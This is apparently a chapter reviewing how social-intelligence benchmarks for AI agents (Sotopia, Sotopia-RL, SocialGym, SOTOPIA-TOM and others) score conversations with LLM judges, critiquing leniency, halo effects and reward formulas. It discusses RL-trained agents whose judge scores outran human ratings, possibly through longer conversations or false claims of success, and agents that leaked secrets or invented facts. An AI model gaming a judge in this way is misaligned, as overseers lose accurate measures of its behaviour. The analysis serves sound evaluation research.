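Language models may well share weaknesses, because they learn from similar text and often from similar kinds of feedback. *Sotopia-RL* reports correlations above 0.7 between different models' ratings of how much each remark contributed, and takes this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o. But a second judge adds less information when it is similar to the first.

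The check also tests the direction of a change better than its size. In *SOTOPIA-π*, GPT-4 and the annotators both gave the trained model a higher goal score than the untrained one, so the model would have passed a test of direction alone, but GPT-4 overstated the improvement by about 75%.

A more direct test would add a false claim of success to the end of conversations in which the agent clearly failed, then have each judge score both versions. If every judge's score rose, agreement among the judges would be weak evidence that their scores are accurate for agents that make such claims.

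The partner results are weaker than the judge results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the partner, the goal score rose by only 0.17, and the overall score fell from 3.35 to 3.24. The study also reports two goal scores, 7.17 and 7.39, for what seems to be the same pairing of the trained model with GPT-4o. If repeated runs can differ by 0.22, a gain of 0.17 may be noise. The training clearly helped with some partners, but its benefit may be small with others.

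### Human ratings in Sotopia-RL

Of these checks, only human ratings could reveal leniency shared by every judge. *Sotopia-RL* reports them for three training methods: the *SOTOPIA-π* method, a version of its own method that rewarded only goal completion, and the full version, which also rewarded relationship and knowledge.

| Training method | GPT-4o's goal score | Annotators' goal score | Gap |
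|---|---|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA-π* method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Full Sotopia-RL method | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

The human annotators ranked the three methods in the same order as GPT-4o, which supports the study's conclusion. But the full method's lead over the *SOTOPIA-π* method shrank from 0.97 points in GPT-4o's ratings to 0.48 in theirs, and its lead over the goal-only version shrank from 0.60 to 0.09. With 28 conversations per method, a lead of 0.09 is far too small to show that the extra rewards helped agents reach their goals.

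GPT-4o's three averages are identical to its scores on the full set of hard tasks, so the study probably compared them with human scores for a smaller sample, which would make the gaps less reliable. There are also no published human scores for the model after the first stage alone, although annotators were supposed to rate it. Without them, we can't say how much of the second stage's 1.05-point gain people would have confirmed.

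In *Sotopia-RL*, as among the trained models in *SOTOPIA-π*, the gap between judge and human scores was largest for the model with the highest judge score. However, the correlation between judge and human ratings was lowest for the most heavily trained model in *SOTOPIA-π*, at 0.58, and highest for the full method in *Sotopia-RL*, at 0.866. Training a model on a judge's ratings may therefore make the judge's average scores for that model too high without always making the judge worse at ranking conversations.

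Longer conversations might partly explain the judges' generous scores. The agent trained with the full method averaged 76.5 words per remark, compared with 37.2 after the first stage, and the average number of turns rose from 14.4 to 19.6, just below the limit of 20. *Sotopia-RL* presents this as evidence that the agent didn't collapse into short, repetitive replies. But an agent that has reached its goal can leave, and most of these conversations seem to have continued until the environment stopped them. If judges tend to score agents higher for saying more, all five could have overrated the trained model. The study doesn't compare scores for conversations of similar length, so we can't tell whether they did.

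Training also made the agent score worse on secret keeping. Across all tasks, its average fell from −0.09 after the first stage to −0.61 with the full method, while the overall score rose from 3.55 to 3.94. The tests with other judges and partners didn't examine this drop, because they reported only goal completion and the overall score. Secret keeping wasn't part of the reward, so training didn't penalize the agent for giving away a secret that helped it reach its goal. GPT-4o gave these scores, and if it misses leaks as often as GPT-4 seemed to in 2023, the real fall may be larger.

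## Which dimensions later studies keep, weight or add

Secret keeping got worse in *Sotopia-RL* partly because the researchers did not reward it. Their method can use all seven dimensions, but they trained the final model only on goal completion, relationship and knowledge. Other researchers have kept different dimensions, changed how a dimension works, or added new ones.

### From seven dimensions to one reward

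Sotopia-RL rewards single remarks, because a successful conversation can contain useless remarks and a failed one can contain good ones. After an episode ends, GPT-4o reads all of it and rates how much each of the agent's remarks contributed to a given dimension. The researchers turn that rating into a share between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the episode's score on the dimension:

remark's score = episode's score × share

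The trained model scored higher for goal completion on Sotopia-hard when GPT-4o knew how the conversation turned out before rating each remark. It scored 7.81, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o rated each remark from the earlier turns alone.

The researchers then rescale each dimension by the lowest and highest scores they observed, and take a weighted average:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

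reward = sum of (weight × rescaled score) / number of dimensions

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose Giselle is haggling over the phone and offers to pay in cash today.

| Dimension | Episode's score | Share | Remark's score | Observed range | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 to 10 | 0.80 |
| Relationship | 3 | 2/3 | 2 | −1 to 4 | 0.60 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 1/3 | 2 | 0 to 8 | 0.25 |

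If every weight is 1, the reward is (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.55. A separate model learns to predict this reward from the conversation so far, and its predictions guide the agent's training.

Rescaling by observed scores changes how much each dimension matters, even when the weights are equal. In the example, an extra point is worth 0.1 on goal completion but 0.2 on relationship, because the observed relationship scores cover half as wide a range. For secret keeping, if the worst remark in the data scored −2, each point would be worth 0.5, five times as much as on goal completion. A single remark that scored −10 would lower that to 0.1, so one extreme case can determine how much every small slip counts.

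The formula also works badly for dimensions that can only lose points. If an agent keeps its secret, the episode scores 0, so every remark gets 0 whatever its share, even one that dodged a probing question. If no agent in the data leaked a secret, the highest and lowest scores are equal and the formula divides by zero.

Negative relationship scores cause a similar problem. If a conversation damages a friendship and scores −4, and GPT-4o rates the agent's apology as the remark that helped the relationship most, the formula as written gives the apology the lowest score of any remark.

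*ALSO* (2026), a paper on agents that adjust their strategy during a conversation, uses a similar-looking formula with all seven dimensions. Its minimum and maximum seem to be the ends of each scale, not the lowest and highest observed scores. If so, the formula only shifts and shrinks the plain average, and no dimension gains influence.

### Why goal, relationship and knowledge

Sotopia-RL keeps relationship and knowledge because, according to the paper, rewarding them helped agents reach their goals, possibly by making the conversation flow better. The paper suggests that other uses might call for other choices, such as relationship for therapy and knowledge for tutoring.

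The table shows how versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with different rewards scored on Sotopia-hard. GPT-4o was the judge, and the partner was always the model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's conversations.

| Rewarded dimensions | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Secret keeping | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 | 0.00 | 3.16 |
| Believability | 6.93 | 2.66 | 4.56 | 0.00 | 3.37 |
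| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 3.49 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 | −0.01 | 3.60 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 | 0.00 | 3.61 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 | −0.26 | 3.80 |
| Same three, goal weighted double | 7.05 | 2.43 | 4.98 | −0.71 | 3.31 |
| Same three, knowledge weighted double | 7.41 | 3.06 | 5.19 | −0.17 | 3.60 |
| Same three, relationship weighted double | 7.27 | 3.00 | 5.95 | −0.33 | 3.67 |
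| Same three plus believability | 6.30 | 2.16 | 4.50 | −0.07 | 3.18 |

Rewarding relationship alone raised the goal score as much as rewarding the goal itself, and slightly more on the full set of tasks (8.33 against 8.11). Combining the three dimensions worked best, scoring 7.9% higher than the best single dimension on the hard tasks.

This looks like good evidence for the combination, but the rows with unequal weights make it less convincing. Doubling the weight on goal makes the reward more like the goal-only one, so we would expect a goal score between 7.21 and 7.81, but it was 7.05. Doubling the weight on relationship also produced a higher knowledge score than doubling the weight on knowledge did, so the weights may be in a different order from the names beside them. According to the main text, the choice of weights has little effect, but the appendix describes unequal weights as consistently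 harmful.

One explanation is that scores vary a lot from one training run to the next. The researchers report a significance test on the goal scores, but a test on the episodes of one trained model can't show whether a second run would give the same result. If runs vary by half a point or so, much of the combination's lead could be due to chance.

The believability result is also puzzling. Rewarding believability alone raised the goal score from 6.76 to 6.93, but adding it to the other three dimensions lowered the score to 6.30, below the untouched imitation model. The believability score also fell to 8.78, the lowest of any version. The researchers suggest that believability has little to do with reaching goals and interfered with the model that predicts rewards, but a bad training run would explain these results at least as well.

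The researchers also argue that combining several dimensions makes the reward predictor more robust. In a separate test, the imitation model wrote several possible replies and the predictor picked one. The agent scored 6.85 on its goal with the combined predictor, 6.97 with the goal-only predictor and 7.04 with the knowledge-only one. The combined predictor was therefore no better at choosing replies, although it might still be better for training.

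Agents leaked secrets in every version that combined the three dimensions without believability, but hardly at all when the researchers rewarded only one dimension. On the full set of tasks, the version with double weight on the goal averaged −1.31 for secret keeping, equivalent to revealing a critical secret in about 13% of episodes. Its overall score was still slightly higher than the imitation model's (3.60 against 3.55). The researchers published no results for rewards based on secret keeping, social rules or material benefit, so we don't know whether adding secret keeping to the reward would have stopped the leaks or lowered other scores.

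*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* treats the six dimensions other than goal completion as possible side effects. The agent writes a strategy before it speaks. A judge predicts how far that strategy would achieve the goal, from 0 to 5, and takes off 1 or 2 points for each other dimension it would violate. A strategy that fully succeeds but gives away a secret therefore gets 3 or 4 instead of 5, which is a much heavier penalty than in the plain average. When the researchers removed this part of the reward, goal completion on Sotopia-hard fell from 7.63 to 7.20 and relationship from 3.40 to 2.96. The part they removed also included the predicted goal score, so the deductions may not be what helped.

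### Believability over forty episodes

*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* puts the same two characters through 40 episodes in a row and gives each agent a memory of earlier episodes. The researchers focus on believability, to see whether an agent stays in character as its memory grows, and on goal completion, to see whether it learns from experience. They also score the other five dimensions but set them aside because those scores vary little between episodes.

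That is a sensible reason to leave a dimension out of a graph, but it doesn't show that nothing happened on that dimension. The judge was GPT-4, which in 2023 seemed to miss many leaked secrets. Secrets may also matter more in a long series of episodes, because a partner who learns one in episode 3 can still use it in episode 30.

The researchers changed the believability score after reading episodes that GPT-4 had rated too highly, mostly late in a series. They wrote a checklist of eight common faults, and GPT-4 marks each item as a pass or a failure:

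believability = initial score − 5 × number of failed items, but never below 0

To check GPT-4's marks, a person reviewed 50 passes and 50 failures for each item.

| What the agent should do | Passes the person rejected | Failures the person rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid repeating sentences | 2 | 8 |
| Stay true to its own character | 7 | 6 |
| Keep to its own goal | 2 | 13 |
| Leave soon after settling its goal | 14 | 8 |
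| Avoid reciting its goal word for word | 17 | 2 |
| Avoid stalling | 11 | 5 |
| Respond to what its partner said | 1 | 13 |
| Open with the current scenario | 3 | 17 |

Across the eight items, the person rejected 18% of the failures, and each of those mistakes would lower an agent's score by up to 5 points. The instructions for leaving promptly, one of the weaker items, also contain an error. They have GPT-4 write 1 when the agent stays too long, although 1 is supposed to mean a pass.

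The penalty is so steep that an agent with an initial score of 9 drops to 4 after one failure and to 0 after two, which makes the 11-point scale close to a three-point scale of "fine", "flawed" and "failed". The annotators' instructions in *Sotopia-RL* were much more lenient. A conversation that kept seeming to wind down and contained a repeated line still deserved an 8 under those instructions, but it could fail two checklist items and score 0.

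If the share of episodes with one failed item rises from 10% to 30%, the average falls by one point, even if the conversations are otherwise just as natural.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024. When the agents had full transcripts of earlier episodes, their scores for believability and goal completion both fell as the series went on, most steeply for GPT-4o. Agents sometimes confused themselves with their partner or pursued a goal from an earlier episode. People paired with a model scored highly throughout.

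The goal scores probably fell because the models struggled to follow a very long text, though the researchers attribute the drop to a lack of social intelligence. In a second test, they replaced the transcripts with summaries of 200 to 300 words per episode, covering what happened, which negotiating tactics worked and what the agent had learned about its partner. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 then stayed near the top of both scales, and Llama 3.1 declined much less.

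Most of the 40 scenarios don't require an agent to remember anything, so the researchers wrote five that do. In these, the agents stayed believable but their goal scores dropped sharply. GPT-4o averaged 6.9 with summaries and 5.9 without memory, so memory helped, but not enough to match people.

One person's approach shows what the models were missing. The person had to borrow $3,000 from a friend who would usually lend about $500. The person remembered from an earlier episode that the friend was a graphic designer with many drawings to do, offered to help with them for a share of the earnings, and got $2,000.

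### New dimensions and measures

*SOTOPIA-S4* lets researchers add dimensions without programming. They describe what the judge should assess and set a range for the score. For a job negotiation, one example is "salary optimality", which measures whether the agent achieved its target salary range and could be scored from 1 to 5. The judge gives a score and a written reason, as it does for the original seven dimensions.

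Adding a dimension makes it easy to score exactly what a researcher wants to measure. But there is no evidence that people would agree with the automatic judge on a new dimension, and the 2023 agreement figures don't apply to it. SOTOPIA-S4 recommends using automatic scores alongside human ones, not in place of them.

The main measures in their own hiring study didn't depend on a judge's opinion. A model playing a hiring manager negotiated salary and start date with a simulated candidate. Both issues had five options, each worth a fixed number of points to each side. A salary of $100,000 gave the manager 6,000 points and the candidate none, while $120,000 did the reverse. The start date was worth up to 2,400 points. The two sides' points always added up to 8,400, so one could gain only at the other's expense.

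The researchers varied the candidate's personality and recorded how often the two sides made a deal and how many points the candidate got.

| Candidate's personality | Share of negotiations with a deal | Candidate's average points |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 95% | 5,227.5 |
| Low agreeableness | 0% | 4,180 |
| Extraverted | 60% | 4,802.5 |
| Introverted | 60% | 4,477.5 |

The researchers conclude that agreeable candidates make more deals and get more points. The difference in deals is striking, but the points are hard to interpret because disagreeable candidates never made a deal and still averaged almost half of the available points. The paper doesn't explain how a failed negotiation earns any. The rows are also inconsistent if the groups were the same size, because the agreeableness rows imply deals in 47.5% of negotiations and the other two imply 60%. The rows may come from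 separate runs.

*SOTOPIA-Ω* adds two measures because agents could get full marks for their goals while repeating themselves or drifting off topic. To measure repetition, a program compares the meaning of each remark with the agent's other remarks. The penalty is small until remarks become very alike. If every pair has a similarity of 0.7 out of 1, the agent scores about 75 out of 100, but at 0.8 it scores 32 and at 0.9 only 1. Untrained Mistral-7B averaged 17.25, the version trained with the study's method 79.70 and GPT-4 91.47. The trained model beat GPT-4 on goal completion, so the goal score alone would not show that it repeats itself more.

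The other new measure is relevance. GPT-4 rates each remark from −1 (off topic) to 1 (entirely about the goal), and a formula converts the average into a final score between about 27 and 73. Untrained Mistral scores 55.69 and the trained version 64.60, a gap of about a fifth of that range.

Kang and colleagues keep the seven original dimensions and add three ratings for how an agent handles information: whether it deals with gaps in what it knows, whether it separates stated facts from assumptions, and whether its response fits what it has learned. An agent doesn't have to ask a question if it already has the information. The judge must link each explanation to particular turns, which makes a rating easier for a person to check. Kang and colleagues describe the three added ratings as exploratory and exclude them from their main results and the training reward.

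### What the papers report

Many papers score all seven dimensions. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), which trains one model to play every character, uses GPT-5 to score each participant on all seven. *Don't Box Me In* (2026), a paper on adapting to a partner's culture, also uses the full rubric. But a paper can score all seven dimensions and report only two. The table lists what six papers from 2025 and 2026 report.

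| Paper | Scores it reports or emphasises | Separate scores for secret keeping and social rules |
|---|---|---|
| *Sotopia-RL* | Goal, believability, relationship, knowledge, overall | In the appendix |
| *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* | Goal, believability | In the appendix, as graphs |
| *SOTOPIA-Ω* | Goal, overall, repetition, relevance | In the appendix |
| *SOTOPIA-S4* | Deals and points | None |
| *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs* | Goal, overall, and relationship in one test | None |
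| *AURA* | All seven, plus an overall score | In the appendix |

Two of the six papers give no separate scores for secret keeping or social rules, and the other four report them in an appendix. The sample is small, and SOTOPIA-S4 is a special case because its study was about hiring rather than the rubric. The omissions are probably due in part to limited space and in part to how little these scores vary.

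AURA's overall quality score of 7.87 out of 10 can obscure its −2.13 for social rules. The overall score is higher than the maximum possible plain average, so it must come from another formula, perhaps one that shifts every scale to run from 0 to 10. With that shift, the social rules score would also be 7.87.

In Sotopia-RL, the leaks are visible only in the appendix. The main results for the hard tasks compare the final model with the imitation model on five scores. The final model scores higher on four of them, and both models score 9.01 on believability.

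## Sotopia scores checked against game results in SocialGym

Researchers usually check a Sotopia judge against human annotators or other judges. Games allow a third check, because a program can apply the rules and work out who won. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran this check on thousands of episodes. Zhou and Sap also worked on the original Sotopia, and their software extends it to larger groups.

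### The tournament

Ten models played 22 games against each other. Some are simple choices, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Others involve bargaining, bluffing or forming alliances. In six "hidden-role" games, such as Werewolves, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them.

The models ranged from the tiny Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, so none was among the strongest available in 2026. Each model played every role and never faced a copy of itself. In team games, a single model played every member of a team.

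For the 18 competitive games, He and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The average rating is 1000, and a player rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time.

The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, read the full transcript of each of the 4,588 episodes and scored every player on the seven dimensions. The table shows each model's rating and average scores. It leaves out material benefit, which averaged 0.0 or 0.1 for every model, and social rules, which averaged 0.0 for all.

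| Model | Elo | Goal | Believability | Knowledge | Relationship | Secret keeping | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1122 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4o | 1066 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 2.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1019 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 5.3 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 2.39 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1019 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 2.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1008 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | −1.3 | 2.33 |
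| Gemma3-12B | 997 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 2.39 |
| Gemma3-4B | 955 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 953 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 4.9 | −0.3 | −1.7 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 934 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 922 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.43 |

### Agreement with the results

He and colleagues examined every pair of players who finished the same competitive episode with different results, 15,501 pairs in all. A pair counted as agreement if the judge gave a higher overall score to the player who had done better, and as half an agreement if the scores were tied. Agreement was 92.5%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

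He and colleagues averaged the scores without goal completion, which we would expect to account for much of the agreement because the goal of most of these games is to win. The average of the other six scores still agreed with the result in 81.0% of pairs.

The match was even closer for whole models. Their average overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their Elo ratings, or 0.95 without goal completion. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models. A high correlation is easier to get for whole models than for single pairs, because each model's average covers more than 1,000 episodes and the models differ a lot in strength.

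The main problem is that the transcripts included the outcome, so the judge could see who had won. The 92.5% figure therefore doesn't show that the judge can recognise good play. The judge might only have read the result and given the winner a higher score.

A better test would remove the result from the transcript and have the judge score the same players again. If agreement without goal completion stayed near 81%, the judge would have to be detecting something in how the players behaved. If it fell to nearly 50%, the judge had probably been relying on the outcome.

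The existing data would also allow a simpler test. In six of the 18 competitive games, including Rock-Paper-Scissors, players don't exchange any messages. Winning at Rock-Paper-Scissors hardly makes a player more believable, so if the judge's other six scores still favour the winner, the result is probably influencing those scores. He and colleagues report the 81.0% only for all the games combined, and games with many players count for more in it. An episode of Werewolves, with two werewolves and four villagers, contributes eight pairs, while a two-player game contributes at most one.

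Even an ideal judge's scores wouldn't match game results perfectly, because a player can do well under the rubric and still lose. In SocialGym's bargaining game, two players repeatedly divide 10 tokens, and a rejected split leaves both with nothing for that round. Accepting 4 tokens is better than getting none, but it puts the opponent further ahead, and the player with more tokens at the end wins. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers below half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted only 22% and won 76%. A judge could reasonably give GPT-5-mini credit for material benefit in a game it lost.

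The 0.98 correlation also applies only to the overall ranking, which mostly follows the hidden-role games. Those games made up 43% of the competitive episodes, and the ranking based on them alone correlated with the overall ranking at 0.96. The ranking for the two competitive economic games was almost uncorrelated with the overall ranking (0.04). Since the judge's average closely tracks the overall ranking, it is weak evidence of which model is best at bargaining.

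### How much the seven scores tell us separately

Two of the seven scores, material benefit and social rules, are almost no use for telling models apart in these games. Material benefit barely moved from 0. For social rules, He and colleagues explain that the judge didn't treat deception within a game as a violation.

This is a sensible reading of the rubric. A werewolf who claims to be a villager is playing the game properly, and the other players have agreed to be lied to. The software also blocks illegal moves, so players have few ways to cheat. A player could still be abusive, but that seems to have been rare or gone unpunished. A model that lies whenever it helps and a model that avoids lying can therefore both get 0, the top score for social rules, and that score doesn't show how honest either would be when selling a phone.

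The scores that do vary tend to rise and fall together. Based on the averages in the table, goal completion has a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with relationship, 0.96 with knowledge, 0.91 with believability and 0.66 with secret keeping.

There are at least three possible explanations. Stronger models may really be better at most things, including staying in character and learning from other players. Some scores also overlap by design, since a villager who works out who the werewolves are has gained knowledge and is more likely to win. The third explanation is a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression, or one striking fact, influences scores that should be separate. For example, a judge might find Giselle more believable because she got the phone for $454, even though she would have said the same things if the seller had refused.

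Studies of other rubrics have found the same pattern. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judge models compare chatbots' answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. An answer can easily be correct but badly written, so correlations this high suggest the judges were barely separating the criteria.

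Feuer and colleagues also found that the judges' overall verdicts often didn't follow from their own scores. Scores on the five criteria left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it didn't reason first. Sotopia-Eval avoids this problem because its overall score is a plain average of the dimension scores, not a separate judgment. But averaging can't separate dimensions that the judge conflated when scoring them.

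Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how many independent patterns a judge's scores contain. Suppose a judge scores answers on four criteria and every score always rises or falls by the same amount. The four columns then contain one pattern. If clarity sometimes moves separately, there are two. The researchers rank the patterns by how much of the variation each explains, then count how many they need:

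effective rank = the smallest number of patterns that together explain at least 95% of the variation

One study tested 14 judges that scored medical advice in three Indian languages for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Eleven of the judges had an effective rank of three or less, while the human scores had a rank of four. The higher human rank doesn't necessarily mean that people were measuring four different things, because random disagreement also raises the rank. Judges with a higher rank also didn't agree more closely with people.

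The same formula gives an effective rank of only two for the ten models' average scores on all seven dimensions in SocialGym. The first pattern, in which nearly all the scores improve together, explains about 93% of the variation. The second pattern comes mostly from secret keeping, along with differences between believability and goal completion. Scores for single episodes may well contain more patterns, since averaging hides cases in which a believable player lost.

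### Signs of a halo effect

High correlations alone can't show a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026) makes this point about essay marking in *LLM Judges as Raters*. A good writer often has both good grammar and a good argument, so an accurate marker's scores for the two should be correlated.

To separate the two, Sunkavalli had 12 judge models score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on five skills. A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. Sunkavalli then measured whether the differences between actual and predicted scores were correlated across skills. Suppose the statistical model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both. If the judge's scores for the two skills keep landing on the same side of the predictions, the judge is probably marking a general impression.

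The raw correlations between skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, while the leftover correlations were much lower, from 0.15 to 0.49. So even a raw correlation of 0.79 could come mostly from real differences between essays.

People show this halo effect too. Sunkavalli compared judges and trained human markers on the same scores for two sets of American essays, and no judge had a larger halo effect than the more affected human marker. For one set, the judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, and the two people were at 0.36 and 0.47. An earlier comparison using different essays had suggested that the judges might be worse. Sunkavalli considers the question open because the size of the measured effect depends heavily on the statistical set-up.

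If a judge has this problem, scoring each criterion separately might help. When Sunkavalli used a separate request for each skill, the median leftover correlation for six cheap judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also scores one criterion at a time in its main tests, citing research on halo effects in human ratings dating back to 1920.

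Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring each criterion separately. This changed the scores a lot but not the ranking of the chatbots, and they conclude that scoring all the criteria at once hadn't caused the problems they found. However, an unchanged ranking doesn't show whether the criteria became more distinct, so this result is compatible with Sunkavalli's.

A Sotopia judge could also score one dimension per request, although it would have to read every transcript seven times. Each request would still contain the whole transcript, including who won the game, so the judge could still find the winner more believable.

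Halo effects also make agreement with human scores harder to interpret. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) studies essays by second-language writers. The overall scores that language models gave these essays correlated strongly with human scores for separate skills, in some cases more strongly than the models' own scores for those skills. A judge can therefore appear to measure a skill without assessing it specifically.

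The same could be true of the 2023 test of GPT-4 as a Sotopia judge. GPT-4's believability scores correlated at 0.45 with the annotators' scores, but it might have reached a similar correlation by scoring its general impression of how well the conversation went. Researchers could check whether GPT-4's believability scores match human believability scores better than GPT-4's goal scores do.

### Secret keeping when secrets matter

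The secret-keeping scores are the best evidence in SocialGym that the judge wasn't only rewarding success. Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. If success had influenced every score, the secret-keeping scores should have correlated with MMLU-Pro too. In the six hidden-role games, their correlation was only 0.10 with MMLU-Pro and 0.09 with GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

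They did correlate with two tests that are more relevant. The correlation was 0.67 with FANToM, which tests whether a model can track what people in a conversation know and believe, and 0.77 with PrivacyLens, which tests whether a model recognises when sharing private information would be inappropriate.

This is much more encouraging than the correlation of 0.22 between GPT-4's secret-keeping scores and the annotators' in 2023. The two figures measure different things, since no person scored secret keeping in SocialGym. But the judge had more to detect in the new games. The models' average secret-keeping scores ranged from −2.0 to −0.8, even though they include games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where nobody has a secret to keep. In the original Sotopia runs, the averages were all close to 0.

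*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that using the same model as judge predicted similar results better than being designed to measure the same thing. A shared judge can't easily explain the correlation with FANToM, though, because FANToM uses multiple-choice questions.

However, with only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.91. The models also come from only three families, so the effective sample is even smaller. All three Gemma models scored higher than every other model on both PrivacyLens and secret keeping, and the four Qwen models had the worst secret-keeping scores. Much of the link with PrivacyLens may therefore be due to how Google trained the Gemma models.

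Two checks that don't depend on the judge support the result. In Chameleon, four "Citizens" know a secret word that the fifth player, the Chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a clue, then they all discuss who the Chameleon is and vote. In Spyfall, the spy is the only player who doesn't know a shared location. A program can search the transcripts for the word or the location.

| Measure of secret keeping | FANToM | PrivacyLens |
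|---|---|---|
| Chameleon: Citizens keep the word out of their clues | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Spyfall: players keep the location out of public discussion | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Judge's scores in six hidden-role games | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The two program-checked measures had correlations of 0.34 to 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and GPQA. These correlations were higher than those for the judge's scores but lower than those for FANToM or PrivacyLens.

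A third privacy test, ConfAIde, seemed to contradict these results, correlating at −0.56 with the judge's scores. It counted a leak whenever a model named the person whose secret was at stake, even if the model was only explaining why it had protected that person. When He and colleagues counted only what the model would have its character say, the correlation rose to 0.19.

The Chameleon figures also leave out the discussion, where the strongest models did worst. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue, but their Citizens named it in the discussion in 70% and 96% of games, respectively. In one game where the word was "rugby", GPT-5-mini's Citizens gave the sensible clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them announced that the clues all pointed to rugby.

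Such leaks matter because a Chameleon who loses the vote can still try to guess the word. The Chameleon guessed correctly in 63% of games where a Citizen had named the word and 15% of games where nobody had. The models seem to leak the word because they are asked to justify their suspicions during the discussion, and the easiest way is to explain how each clue fits the word.

The high leak rates may be partly due to the instructions, which list the Chameleon among the players in the discussion but include no warning to the Citizens that it reads what they write. A person would probably realise this without a warning, but the leak rates might fall a lot if the prompt included one.

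Searching for a word works well when the secret is one word. In a manual check of 40 Chameleon episodes that the program had flagged, a player had stated or confirmed the word in 36. A word search wouldn't work for Donovan or Sasha, who could give themselves away in many different phrases.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks more complicated secrets into separate facts, each with a rule about who may learn it. Its 160 workplace scenarios involve groups of three to five agents, who can speak to everyone or send private messages. In one scenario, a manager, a finance officer and an HR officer plan layoffs, and the HR officer mustn't reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave.

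The judge, GPT-5.2, checks the transcript against these facts one at a time, and a program calculates the scores from its answers. Two of the researchers checked the judge's decisions in 30 transcripts and found that 94.7% of the decisions were correct. As with Sotopia's own judge, that figure doesn't show how many of the actual leaks the judge caught.

GPT-4o had a serious violation rate of 9.9% with ordinary instructions and 2.7% with instructions to keep track of what the other agents believed.

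YS and colleagues combine four measures in a geometric mean: privacy, sharing the right facts, asking the right people and getting information quickly. They do this to stop good results on the other three from making up for a privacy leak. But all four measures run from 0 to 1, and only a severe failure on one of them lowers the combined score much. If privacy is scored as one minus the violation rate, a 10% violation rate multiplies the combined score by 0.9 to the power of 1/4, or about 0.97. GPT-4o's combined score rose from 15% to 40% with the new instructions, and most of that increase must have come from the three measures other than privacy.

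## Pairwise choices and pass-or-fail items in newer benchmarks

*SOTOPIA-TOM* replaces a single score for secret keeping with a series of questions about separate facts. Several other recent benchmarks also use questions instead of a judge's score from 0 to 10, such as which of two replies is better, whether an agent did one particular thing, or what one character has worked out about another. These questions can be easier to answer consistently, but the answers leave out some of what a scale can record.

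### Choosing the better reply

In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare two replies to the same conversation. In one scenario, Alex and Jamie used to work at the same tech company. Alex left to start a business and has just raised money, while Jamie stayed and now faces a restructuring. They meet for coffee, and Jamie mentions answering emails at 2 a.m. Two unnamed models each write Alex's next turn and his private thoughts about what both men feel and want.

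The annotators choose A, B, "both good" or "both poor" and explain their choice. Their comments must be specific, so calling a reply "clearer" isn't enough. An invented fact counts against a reply unless it follows naturally from the scenario. Under that rule, the trained agent that claimed to have connections in the catering industry would probably have lost marks. Annotators should also mark down a compromise that solves the immediate problem but makes the character look weak and causes trouble later.

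Both models reply to the same conversation, so neither is disadvantaged by a worse partner, as agents can be in Sotopia. But each model writes only one turn, so the comparison doesn't show how Jamie would respond. A tactful reply can win even if it wouldn't have helped Alex.

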